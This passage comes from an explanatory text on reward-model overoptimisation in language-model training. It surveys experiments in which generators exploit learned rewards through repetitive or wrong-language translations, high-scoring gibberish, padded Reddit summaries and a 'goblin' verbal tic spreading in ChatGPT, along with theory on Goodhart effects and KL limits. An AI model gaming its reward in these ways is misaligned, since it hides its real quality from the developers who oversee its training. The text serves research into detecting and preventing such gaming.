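This reasoning applies even when the reward model judges short text correctly, and a recent experiment suggests that it explains at least part of the effect. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two open language models to write long answers, with a language model as the judge. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge found no unsupported sentence in it, and 0 otherwise. For Qwen3-4B, the share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41%, but the average number of factual sentences fell from 16.0 to 11.7, and a score for covering the points a good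 answer should contain fell from 0.46 to 0.33. For an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the number of factual sentences fell from 19.4 to 8.6. In early runs its answers shrank so quickly that the researchers set a fixed penalty for very short ones.

When Wang and colleagues also rewarded coverage and gave some weight to overall preference, both models covered more than they had before training, and the share of fully supported answers was still higher too. The researchers had changed what they rewarded without making the judge any better at assessing short answers.

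### Long translations that repeat themselves

Pang and colleagues found a clearer case of missing data in German-to-English translation. Their reward came from a small version of BLEURT, with about 30 million parameters. BLEURT is a network that compares a translation with a human reference and predicts how experts would rate it. Training raised the translator's average BLEURT score on the test set from 63.9 to 65.5, which would usually count as a success.

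The researchers measured repetition as the share of three-token sequences in a translation that had already occurred in it. Of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT, only 58 had a share above 40%, and about 0.01% were longer than 180 tokens. The researchers therefore looked at source sentences of more than 180 tokens, which tend to have long translations. In the human translations of these sentences, about 12% of the three-token sequences were repeats. In the generator's translations, the share rose well above 12% during training, while their BLEURT scores also rose. One translation, with a share just under 40%, ended by repeating "and then, you know" many times.

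BLEURT did not give repetitive translations lower scores. Over the first 45,000 training steps, translations with more than 40% repetition scored 42.7 on average, and those with less than 20% scored 42.3.

Equal scores explain why training did not remove the repetition, but they don't fully explain why it increased. Repetition may raise a translation's score even though the averages are equal. Repetitive translations probably come more often from hard sentences, whose translations score badly whatever the generator writes. If so, repetitive translations that match the average score of clean ones would outscore clean translations of the same sentences. Pang and colleagues did not make that comparison.

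The failure was also confined to very long sentences, whose scores were far below the overall average. The translator may have improved on ordinary sentences, but the researchers report no human ratings to settle this. Part of the shift was present from the start, because the source sentences were longer than almost anything in BLEURT's training data.

Pang and colleagues tried KL penalties with β between 0.01 and 0.1, and repetition was a problem even at the larger values. The proxy reward, BLEURT, was highest on validation data at β = 0.05 rather than at the weakest penalty. The KL penalty is poorly suited to stopping repetition because the reference model often gives repetitive text a high probability. Once a text has begun to loop, another repetition usually adds very little to the penalty.

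### Fluent text in the wrong place

A reward model judges a text together with its input, so ordinary text can be unfamiliar to it when paired with the wrong input. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models to score well on several automatic quality metrics. When the metric was BLEURT, the English-to-German model began to produce the same clumsy hotel review regardless of the source sentence. Two versions of the review, differing by one capital letter, made up more than a third of the 3,003 test translations. BLEURT scored the review between 0.83 and 0.90, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, when the reference translation was "123", the single letter "a", or a wish for sunshine.

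The translator could easily produce a hotel review because its training data contained many of them. BLEURT was trained mainly on ratings of attempted translations, which are rarely fluent paragraphs on another subject. Translation models that output English stayed stable when they were also trained with BLEURT.

Newer measures have similar gaps. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model that translates between about a hundred languages. The only reward, apart from a small KL penalty (β = 0.01), was MetricX, which they describe as the best measure in a 2024 competition. The share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% before training to 92.43% afterwards. The average length of a translation fell from 83 tokens to 40, compared with 62 for the human references.

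MetricX, which scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best), gave −2.36 to a Korean translation of an English sentence that was supposed to be translated into Chinese. It gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase of the same sentence. A generator could get a perfect score by copying the source. The translations that annotators rate are nearly always in a different language from the source, so MetricX's training data included few copies with bad ratings.

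The Korean translation is easier to explain because, in this setup, MetricX received the source sentence and the translation but not the name of the requested language. It therefore could not detect that Korean was the wrong language. More annotations would not have helped unless the developers also changed the reward model's input.

*Translation with Thought* (2026) reports the same problem with a different family of measures. When a model was trained on COMET scores alone, its reward stayed high while its overlap with human translations fell rapidly, as it began to write vague paraphrases and copy words from the source text.

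### High scores for gibberish

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, April 2026) showed that leading reward models can prefer text that no reader would take for an answer. The researchers tested two models with 8 billion parameters each, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of accuracy. They used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring strings, set up so that the reward model received text that was not ordinary language. They ran two versions of the search against each model and compared the results with answers to the same 100 prompts from OpenAI's GPT-5.

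| | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Average score of random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Average score of gibberish, in the two searches | 33.6 and 43.8 | 16.9 and 14.8 |
| Share of gibberish scoring above GPT-5's answer | 97.6% and 100% | 97.9% and 92.9% |

The winning strings mixed fragments of several languages and computer code, often repeated many times. For a prompt requesting a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one search produced a string that scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

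These reward models overrate particular strings that a search can find, but they do not favour gibberish in general, since random tokens almost never outscore GPT-5's answers. The scores were also erratic. In one search against the Llama-based model, the first 1,792 tokens of a typical string scored about 7, well below GPT-5's average, and adding the next 256 tokens raised the score above 30.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such text, because it normally includes a KL penalty that would penalize gibberish heavily. The searches had no such penalty. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which tested an earlier reward model, the highest-scoring text found by search scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for text from the generator, Llama 2-chat. But the generator's probability of writing that text was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Under the exponential tilting formula, an advantage of 1.9 points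 makes up for such a low probability only if β is below about 0.0014, far less than the 0.05 used in the Reddit project.

Some developers now train without a KL penalty, but their generators would still have to find the high-scoring gibberish. Ordinary training starts from sensible answers, and the first changes toward gibberish produce text that scores badly. At the start of one search, the scrambled text had an average score of −18 and beat GPT-5's answers about 1% of the time. Training would have pushed a generator that could also write normal answers back toward them.

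In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a generator against a reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They measured true quality with a larger gold reward model. Only about 1% of the final texts received an above-average reward from the model used in training but had a true quality far below the original generator's usual level. Most were good answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

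The translation models ended up producing bad text even though no one was searching for weaknesses in their reward models. They could already produce such text before reinforcement learning. The multilingual model sometimes used the wrong language, and the German model had learned from hotel reviews.

### Whether larger networks extrapolate better

Most of the reward models in these experiments were small, and the Sudoku classifiers were tiny. A reward model built on a large language model might detect repetition or nonsense without annotated examples, because the language model has already been trained on a broad range of text. Some evidence supports this. The larger Reddit reward model judged summaries of news articles about as well as labellers did, despite being trained only on Reddit posts, and the leading models in 2026 gave random tokens low scores.

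These results concern typical unfamiliar text, however, and reinforcement learning favors text that scores unusually well. Bukharin and colleagues trained a generator to find readable text that a reward model overrated, and it found such text for models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. The smallest model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the largest to answers without punctuation. In the pairs this search produced, human judges disagreed with the reward model's preference 100%, 83% and 79% of the time, respectively.

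Those figures are weak evidence that the rate falls with model size, because the three models had different training data and the difference between the last two is within the margin of error. With another language model as the judge, the rates were 99%, 71% and 76%.

A large reward model may well represent that a text lacks punctuation. But if nearly every text in the annotated pairs was properly punctuated, nothing in training forces the reward to depend on it. A larger model has more knowledge, but the annotations still determine which parts of that knowledge affect the score.

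### What disagreement between reward models reveals

If scores for unfamiliar text depend on chance details of training, separately trained reward models should often give the same unfamiliar text different scores. A developer could use these differences to detect such text without knowing in advance what it looks like. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to track these differences during training, along with texts that score unusually high but do badly on independent checks.

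Bukharin and colleagues tested the idea with two reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. On ordinary text from the original generator, disagreement between the models was almost uncorrelated with true quality (−0.05). On text from their search, it was strongly correlated with lower quality (−0.70). Because the search looked for text on which the two models disagreed, the second result shows that very large disagreements are a sign of low quality, but not how much of the bad text from an ordinary training run would cause disagreement.

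Errors peculiar to one network are the easiest to expose, and the texts that fooled one of the two larger reward models did not fool the other. But two networks can share an error when their training data have the same gap or when both lack the same information. The Korean translation scored 97.9 out of 100 on xCOMET, a measure from a different developer, so both measures rated a translation in the wrong language as excellent. Combining several reward models, a common remedy, also fails to expose errors that the models share.

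## How much optimisation a learned reward can bear

Early in training, most changes that raise a reward model's score also improve the text. Overoptimisation begins when the proxy reward keeps rising but the true reward falls. To find this point in the Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of generators against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human-written summaries.

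Light optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With heavier optimisation, their approval fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. The project's final generators stopped at KL divergences of 14 and 18, while its published examples of overoptimised text come from a generator that had reached 250.

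That generator summarised a post about a broken fridge as "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The summary continued with a complaint about the effect on the lease and ended with "pls halp". The generator used nearly the same template for posts about gymnastics, old scars and a lazy colleague. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the summaries still give the rough gist of each post, so the generator had kept some of the qualities that the reward model correctly rewarded.

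The begging at the end may have come from a fault that appeared in another of the project's tests. The researchers added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the summary with the pointless question higher about 66% of the time. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so summaries that ended with a question probably got good ratings in the training data.

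This decline differs from ordinary overfitting, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes as accuracy rising on the training data while falling on held-out data, with both figures measuring the same task. A developer can detect overfitting by testing on new inputs. An overoptimised generator can get high proxy rewards on new inputs too, so the developer needs a different measure of quality to detect the decline.

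### A large reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole curve with human labels would be expensive, because neighbouring points on it differ only slightly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores counted as the truth. A 1.2-billion-parameter generator wrote pairs of replies to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always choosing the reply it scored higher. The researchers held out a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest.

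They then optimised the generator against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by PPO with no KL penalty, and had the gold model score the results. They set the starting generator's average to zero, so R below is the gain in true reward. Because KL divergence grows like a squared distance, they used its square root, d = √KL, as the measure of how far the generator had moved. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

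best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. β here is not the strength of the KL penalty. For best-of-n, the peak is where the slope α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
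|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | α/β | exp(α/β) |

A generator under best-of-n therefore loses its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak. Under reinforcement learning, this happens at e² times the peak value, or about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried formulas without that flaw, but those formulas either extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient.

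The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is log 1,000 − 0.999, or about 5.9. The formula then predicted the results of new experiments up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.0. Using sixty times as many candidates increased d, the square root of the KL divergence, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to do much damage.

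Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score and to move past it. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence of 10 therefore does not indicate the same amount of optimisation for both methods. Some changes to a generator increase its KL divergence without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

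One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole sentence higher than "A sponge".

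Gao and colleagues regard it as their main limitation that the experiment measures how a proxy departs from its labels but leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want. If annotators prefer a persuasive falsehood, as they did in some of the earlier experiments, a gold model fitted to their choices will score it as an improvement. True reward could then start to fall earlier than it does on the gold curve.

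### Bigger reward models, more data and bigger generators

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could hold α constant across all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small fall in β can shift it substantially. For example, cutting β by a seventh raises α/β from 3 to 3.5 and multiplies the KL divergence at the peak by 2.7. A developer would therefore need a very accurate estimate of β to predict the peak from the formula.

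More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons didn't raise the gold score compared with one pass, but a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

There was also weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of how much model size or the amount of training data contributed to that loss. Held-out loss may therefore help predict how well reward models withstand optimisation when they belong to the same family and were trained on the same kind of data. This is consistent with the Sudoku experiments, where the held-out data had the same flaw as the training data.

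Retraining the proxy during the run should delay the decline. Suppose a developer divides a run of distance d into k equal stages and fits a new reward model before each. If the stage distances sum to d and the coefficients α and β stay the same, the total gain is k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), or d(α − β log d + β log k), so retraining adds βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it. It must fail for large k, because the stages become short and the formula does not hold over short distances.

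The generator's size made little difference to over-optimisation. The 6-billion-parameter generator began with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. But both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that agents with larger networks often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. The study, which Skalse and colleagues cited, used nine hand-built faulty proxies covering traffic control, a pandemic response, an Atari game and insulin dosing. The researchers varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand. As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at some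 threshold size.

In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true reward favoured short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the cars already on the road. Large ones stopped the car on the slip road, which kept the more numerous cars on the motorway moving fast but left its passengers stuck. But in the Atari game, where the proxy rewarded surviving without shooting, larger networks usually flew better and also scored more points.

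Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. A small network trained from nothing may be unable to represent the strategy that exploits a proxy, whereas a pretrained generator of either size can already write many kinds of bad answers. Pan and colleagues also compared agents after training, regardless of how far training had moved each one, while Gao and colleagues compared generators at the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger generator starts with a better prior, in the terms of Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account, and so doesn't optimise the reward any harder. They tested only two sizes, so their result is poor evidence about generators a hundred times larger.

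### Why noise alone does not make quality fall

Some of the gap between proxy and gold scores comes from ordinary selection. Suppose a text's proxy score is its true quality X plus an independent error Z. Texts with high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have lucky errors. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If X and Z are normally distributed with means of zero, then

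E[X | X + Z = c] = c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, true quality rises on average by half as much as the score. A text that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better, and one that scores 4 points above is 2 points better. Noise of this kind makes the curve less steep but cannot turn it downward, so something else must have caused the fall in gold scores.

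*Catastrophic Goodhart* reaches a similar conclusion for training with a KL penalty. It proves that weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit if true quality has no upper limit, the errors are independent of it, and extreme values of both are sufficiently rare. It suggests that the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiment happened because the errors depended on quality.

The errors need not favour bad text on average for this to happen. In an example from the same paper, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad texts exactly right, but on texts within one point of average it makes errors with a standard deviation of 2. Its errors average zero at every level of quality. Texts that score above 1 have an average true quality of about 0.74, since many of them really are good. Among texts that score above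 4 the average is only about 0.32, because nearly all of these are ordinary texts with large positive errors. As the threshold rises further the average climbs again, but only towards 1, the top of the range in which errors occur. (The paper gives this limit as 0, which seems to be a slip.)

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's errors on text unlike its training data, which they call extremal Goodhart. They interpret the α term as reflecting how much of the selection goes to noise, and the β term as reflecting the errors on unfamiliar text. This fits the finding that larger proxies have a smaller β, although one can't tell from the formulas which kind of error caused the decline.

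Gans models a spurious correlation that has the same effect with the reward r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the chance that a reader would accept the text, s is a spurious feature, and α is now a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, a plain reply has q = 0.8 and s = 0, and a padded reply has q = 0.6 and s = 1. The padded reply gets a reward of 0.8 and the plain one 0.4, so training on this reward lowers acceptance from 80% towards 60%. The same reward would have predicted acceptance well in the annotated data if most padded replies there were better than most plain ones.

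### What a given number of comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If a developer has M comparisons and lets the generator move by at most a KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

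Their model has a large pool of responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is admissible. The annotators' comparisons are the only information about which responses are good, and before optimisation the generator's choice of response does not depend on reward.

The proof bounds the gain in two ways, one of which uses the KL limit. By a standard inequality, moving a distribution by a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

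The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are admissible for a given prompt. A response that no annotator compared with anything has only an average expected reward, so even perfect use of the data can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean, which gives a bound of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The gain cannot exceed either bound.

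Aouad and colleagues show that the bounds are nearly attainable by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair, which gives a full ranking. Choosing the highest-ranked admissible response then comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound when M and K are large.

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the data bound is 3.9 standard deviations. With a million comparisons it is 4.5, so ten times the annotation allows at most 14% more. The model implies a KL budget of about log(pM), which is 6.9 for the smaller dataset and 9.2 for the larger. In best-of-n sampling, these budgets correspond to about 2,700 and 27,000 candidates, so under this rule a developer with ten times the data can use ten times as many candidates.

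Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of the amount of training data, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, grouped them into 300 pairs per prompt, and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

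For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and one in log M for 99.0%, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Returns to more comparisons clearly diminish quickly, but the exact curve is less certain. When the labels were noisy, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M did. √log M fitted the larger proxies better. The researchers added comparisons by adding prompts, always with 300 pairs each, so the results don't show what happens when annotators compare more answers to the same prompts.

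The formula explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proof that the bound is attainable assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of each response's reward given the data. The expected true reward of any policy then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimising past the budget would waste effort but do no harm. Real reward models systematically overrate some texts, and the theoretical model leaves that out.

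The budget is also hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of existing responses, without training a generator or collecting human labels. For the 64,832 comparisons of the Reddit project, log M is 11.1, and any p below 1 would make the budget smaller. Both final generators exceeded 11.1, with KL divergences of 14 and 18, but labellers still preferred their summaries to the human-written ones. This isn't surprising if much of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning comes from changes that don't affect the reward.

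Aouad and colleagues cite work from 2024 that found the same rise and fall in methods that train the generator directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

### Penalties and early stopping

If quality rises and then falls, a developer can try to stop optimising near the peak. Developers usually use a KL penalty for this, but its strength is hard to choose in advance.

If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the exponential-tilting formula gives the optimal generator a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from that model, where β is the strength of the penalty. Halving β should then quadruple the divergence. In the Reddit project, generators trained against one reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0, so halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 multiplied the divergence by five.

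Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did no more for the gold score than early stopping. Whatever the penalty's strength, the gold score depended only on the generator's KL divergence from its starting point. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they tested it with one size of generator and one size of proxy.

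Some of the evidence for the penalty fits this account. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone, removing the penalty lowered win rates on two of three collections. The unpenalised generators may have moved too far from where they started, and stopping training sooner might have worked as well as the penalty.

A penalty still has practical benefits. A run with a strong enough penalty eventually stabilises, whereas a run without one keeps changing and someone has to stop it at the right time. The penalty also helps keep the generator's writing varied and strongly discourages gibberish.

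The developer cannot find the peak from either method alone. Choosing the penalty or the stopping point by proxy reward favours whichever generator best exploits the proxy, as happened in the first Sudoku experiment. The developer needs an independent measure of quality, and detecting small differences takes many judgements. With 400 human comparisons for each of two saved generators, a difference between win rates of 60% and 65% is about one and a half standard errors. With 1,600 each, it is nearly three. Human ratings may also keep rising after true quality has peaked, as they did when Wen and colleagues' models learned to argue more convincingly for wrong answers.

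Stopping optimisation early also limits its benefits. A penalty strong enough to keep a rare bad pattern rare will do the same to an equally rare good pattern with the same reward advantage. Neither method does much about patterns that were common from the start, such as repetition, or about preferences that the generator and the reward model share.

### High rewards within a small KL limit

A KL limit applies to the average across prompts, so a generator can change greatly on a few prompts and stay within the limit. If its KL divergence is 10 on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the rest, the average is only 0.1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* takes this argument further and proves that, for some kinds of error, no KL limit above zero bounds the average proxy reward.

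The condition is that the errors have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Very large errors are then rare, but not rare enough to offset their size. A generator can make them slightly more common with only a small KL penalty, and it receives an enormous reward when they occur.

Suppose that, on text from the reference model, the reward model's error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x of at least 1. One text in a billion then has an error above 1,000, and these errors average 1,500. A generator that produces such texts 1% of the time and otherwise writes as before gains about 15 points of average reward, at a KL divergence of 0.15 from the reference model. If it instead produces texts with errors above a million, once in every 100,000 texts, it gains about the same reward at a KL divergence of only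 0.0003. Larger errors, produced more rarely, can give the same gain at a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes.

The generator's proxy reward is much higher, but its average true quality barely changes because 99,999 texts in 100,000 are unchanged. This assumes that true quality does not also have a heavy tail. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 15 points would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5, and even a loose limit on KL divergence would prevent that increase.

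By the theorem, such generators exist, but training may not find them, because texts this rare would probably never appear among its samples. The reward models tested in the paper also seem to lack heavy tails. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were another's for 30,000 strings of random tokens. The first model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Samples of that size are too small to reveal much about texts as rare as one in a billion, and the paper's more thorough search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

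A reward with an upper and lower bound has no heavy tail, so bounding the score rules out this failure. It doesn't stop ordinary overoptimisation, which a moderate error repeated in every text is enough to cause. It also doesn't help when extreme values are real, as with a trading system's profits, because the bound hides differences that matter.

### Imitation and discriminators

A developer can also restrain the generator by continuing to train it on human text, as Lewis and colleagues did with their negotiation agents. The imitation loss is the average of −log π(y|x) over human-written texts, and it grows when the generator makes those texts less likely.

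The imitation loss on human text protects against a different kind of change than the KL penalty does. Suppose a generator writes some bad pattern half of the time and otherwise writes as it did before. If the pattern never occurs in human text, the generator now gives every human text half its former probability, so the imitation loss rises by log 2, or 0.69, however strange the pattern is. The KL divergence from the reference model is 2.8 if the reference model writes the pattern once in a thousand texts, and 6.2 if it writes it once in a million. The imitation loss therefore heavily penalises abandoning ordinary writing altogether but only lightly penalises adding a bad habit to it. It also pulls the generator back towards the flaws in human text.

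Another option is a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the generator's texts from human ones. The developer adds the discriminator's score to the reward and keeps retraining the discriminator as the generator changes. If the generator starts to put ellipses everywhere, the discriminator learns to identify its text by them and gives any text containing them a lower score.

An ideal discriminator trained on equal numbers of human and generated texts would output the probability D that a text is human. Its log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), equal log[p(y|x)/π(y|x)], where p and π are the distributions of human and generated text y given a prompt x. Averaged over the generator's output, the log-odds equal minus the KL divergence of the generator from human text. Adding them to the reward therefore works like a KL penalty with human writing in place of the reference model. This would fix one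 weakness of the usual penalty, which penalises repetitive text too little.

A real discriminator is another learned model, and the generator can exploit its errors too. Even an ideal discriminator would penalise improvements on human writing. Labellers preferred the Reddit generators' summaries to the human ones, and a discriminator could have learned to recognise the generated summaries by the qualities that made them better.

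## How a rewarded habit spreads beyond where it was rewarded

A developer can reward a habit on one kind of request and later find it in answers to quite different ones. This happens partly because a generator uses the same parameters for every request, so an update that improves its score on one request also changes its answers to others. It also happens because developers reuse a generator's texts to train later models or to collect preferences, and the habits in those texts carry over.

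### The same parameters for every request

Suppose a generator uses a creature word such as "goblin" in 4% of its replies when instructed to write playfully, and in 0.05% of its other replies. In a simple model, the log-odds of the word are *a* for an ordinary reply and *a* + *b* for a playful one. The developer rewards creature words only in playful replies. If training raises *a* by 1, it multiplies the odds of the word by about 2.7 in both kinds of reply, so the word appears in 10% of playful replies and 0.14% of ordinary ones. Raising *b* by 1 instead would leave ordinary replies unchanged, but it would earn the same reward, because ordinary replies don't affect the reward.

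Strengthening one habit can also change others. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to strengthen 24 traits, one at a time, in three language models. One of their methods was reinforcement learning with another model's score for the trait as the reward. In successful runs, the other traits shifted on average by about a quarter as much as the target trait. This average counts increases and decreases alike, and some shifts occurred whichever trait the researchers targeted, so not all of the change came from strengthening a particular trait.

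Fine-tuning models on examples of cooperation also made them comply more with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger language model, predicted such side effects only moderately well, with a rank correlation of about 0.35 at best.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the best-documented case of such spread in a commercial product. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

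Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for playful language and enthusiasm for the world's strangeness. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt probably accounts for part of the difference, since it encouraged whimsical metaphors.

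OpenAI then compared texts that the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the texts with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This figure shows how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how large it was. Even a small advantage can spread a word, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

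The comparison also doesn't show which feature of the texts the reward favoured. Texts that mentioned goblins may have been more playful throughout, so the reward could have favoured the playfulness and encouraged goblins only as a side effect. Rescoring the same texts with "goblin" replaced by a duller word would help separate the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test.

The company applied this reward only under the Nerdy prompt. As creature words became more common in samples with that prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. In the simple model above, this happens when training raises a and leaves b unchanged. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This is the most likely explanation, though the company does not describe a training run without the Nerdy reward that would confirm it.

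OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and words for creatures, such as "goblin" and "gremlin", became rarer in GPT-5.4's replies. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, but it used these words more than GPT-5.4 did without the Nerdy prompt. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

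OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins or any other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

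OpenAI does not explain how it built the Nerdy reward or whether the reward was learned from human annotations. It might have been a reward model fitted to people's choices, or a language model checking replies against a description of the personality. The case is therefore not evidence that annotators liked goblins, and it does not show which of the three causes inflated the scores. It is still good evidence of what happens after a reward begins to favour a habit, because training adjusts a generator to the scores it receives, wherever they come from.

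### Training on the generator's own texts

OpenAI describes the second kind of spread as a feedback loop. Rewarding a playful style raises the scores of some texts that contain a tic, so the model writes the tic more often. Developers then use the model's texts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them, and the tic becomes more habitual.

This kind of reuse is normal. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes modern training as many rounds in which a model writes new texts, a reward model or another language model scores them, and the developer uses the results for further training.

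Imitation alone should not make a tic more common. If 1% of a generator's texts contain the tic and its successor imitates a random sample of them perfectly, the successor will also use it about 1% of the time. Selection changes this. Suppose the generator writes two texts for each prompt, the developer keeps the one with the higher score, and a text with the tic beats one without it 60% of the time. If p is the share of texts with the tic, the share among the chosen texts is

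p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6,

which is about 1.2p when p is small. After ten rounds of selection and imitation, the share has risen from 1% to 5.9%, and after twenty it is 29%.

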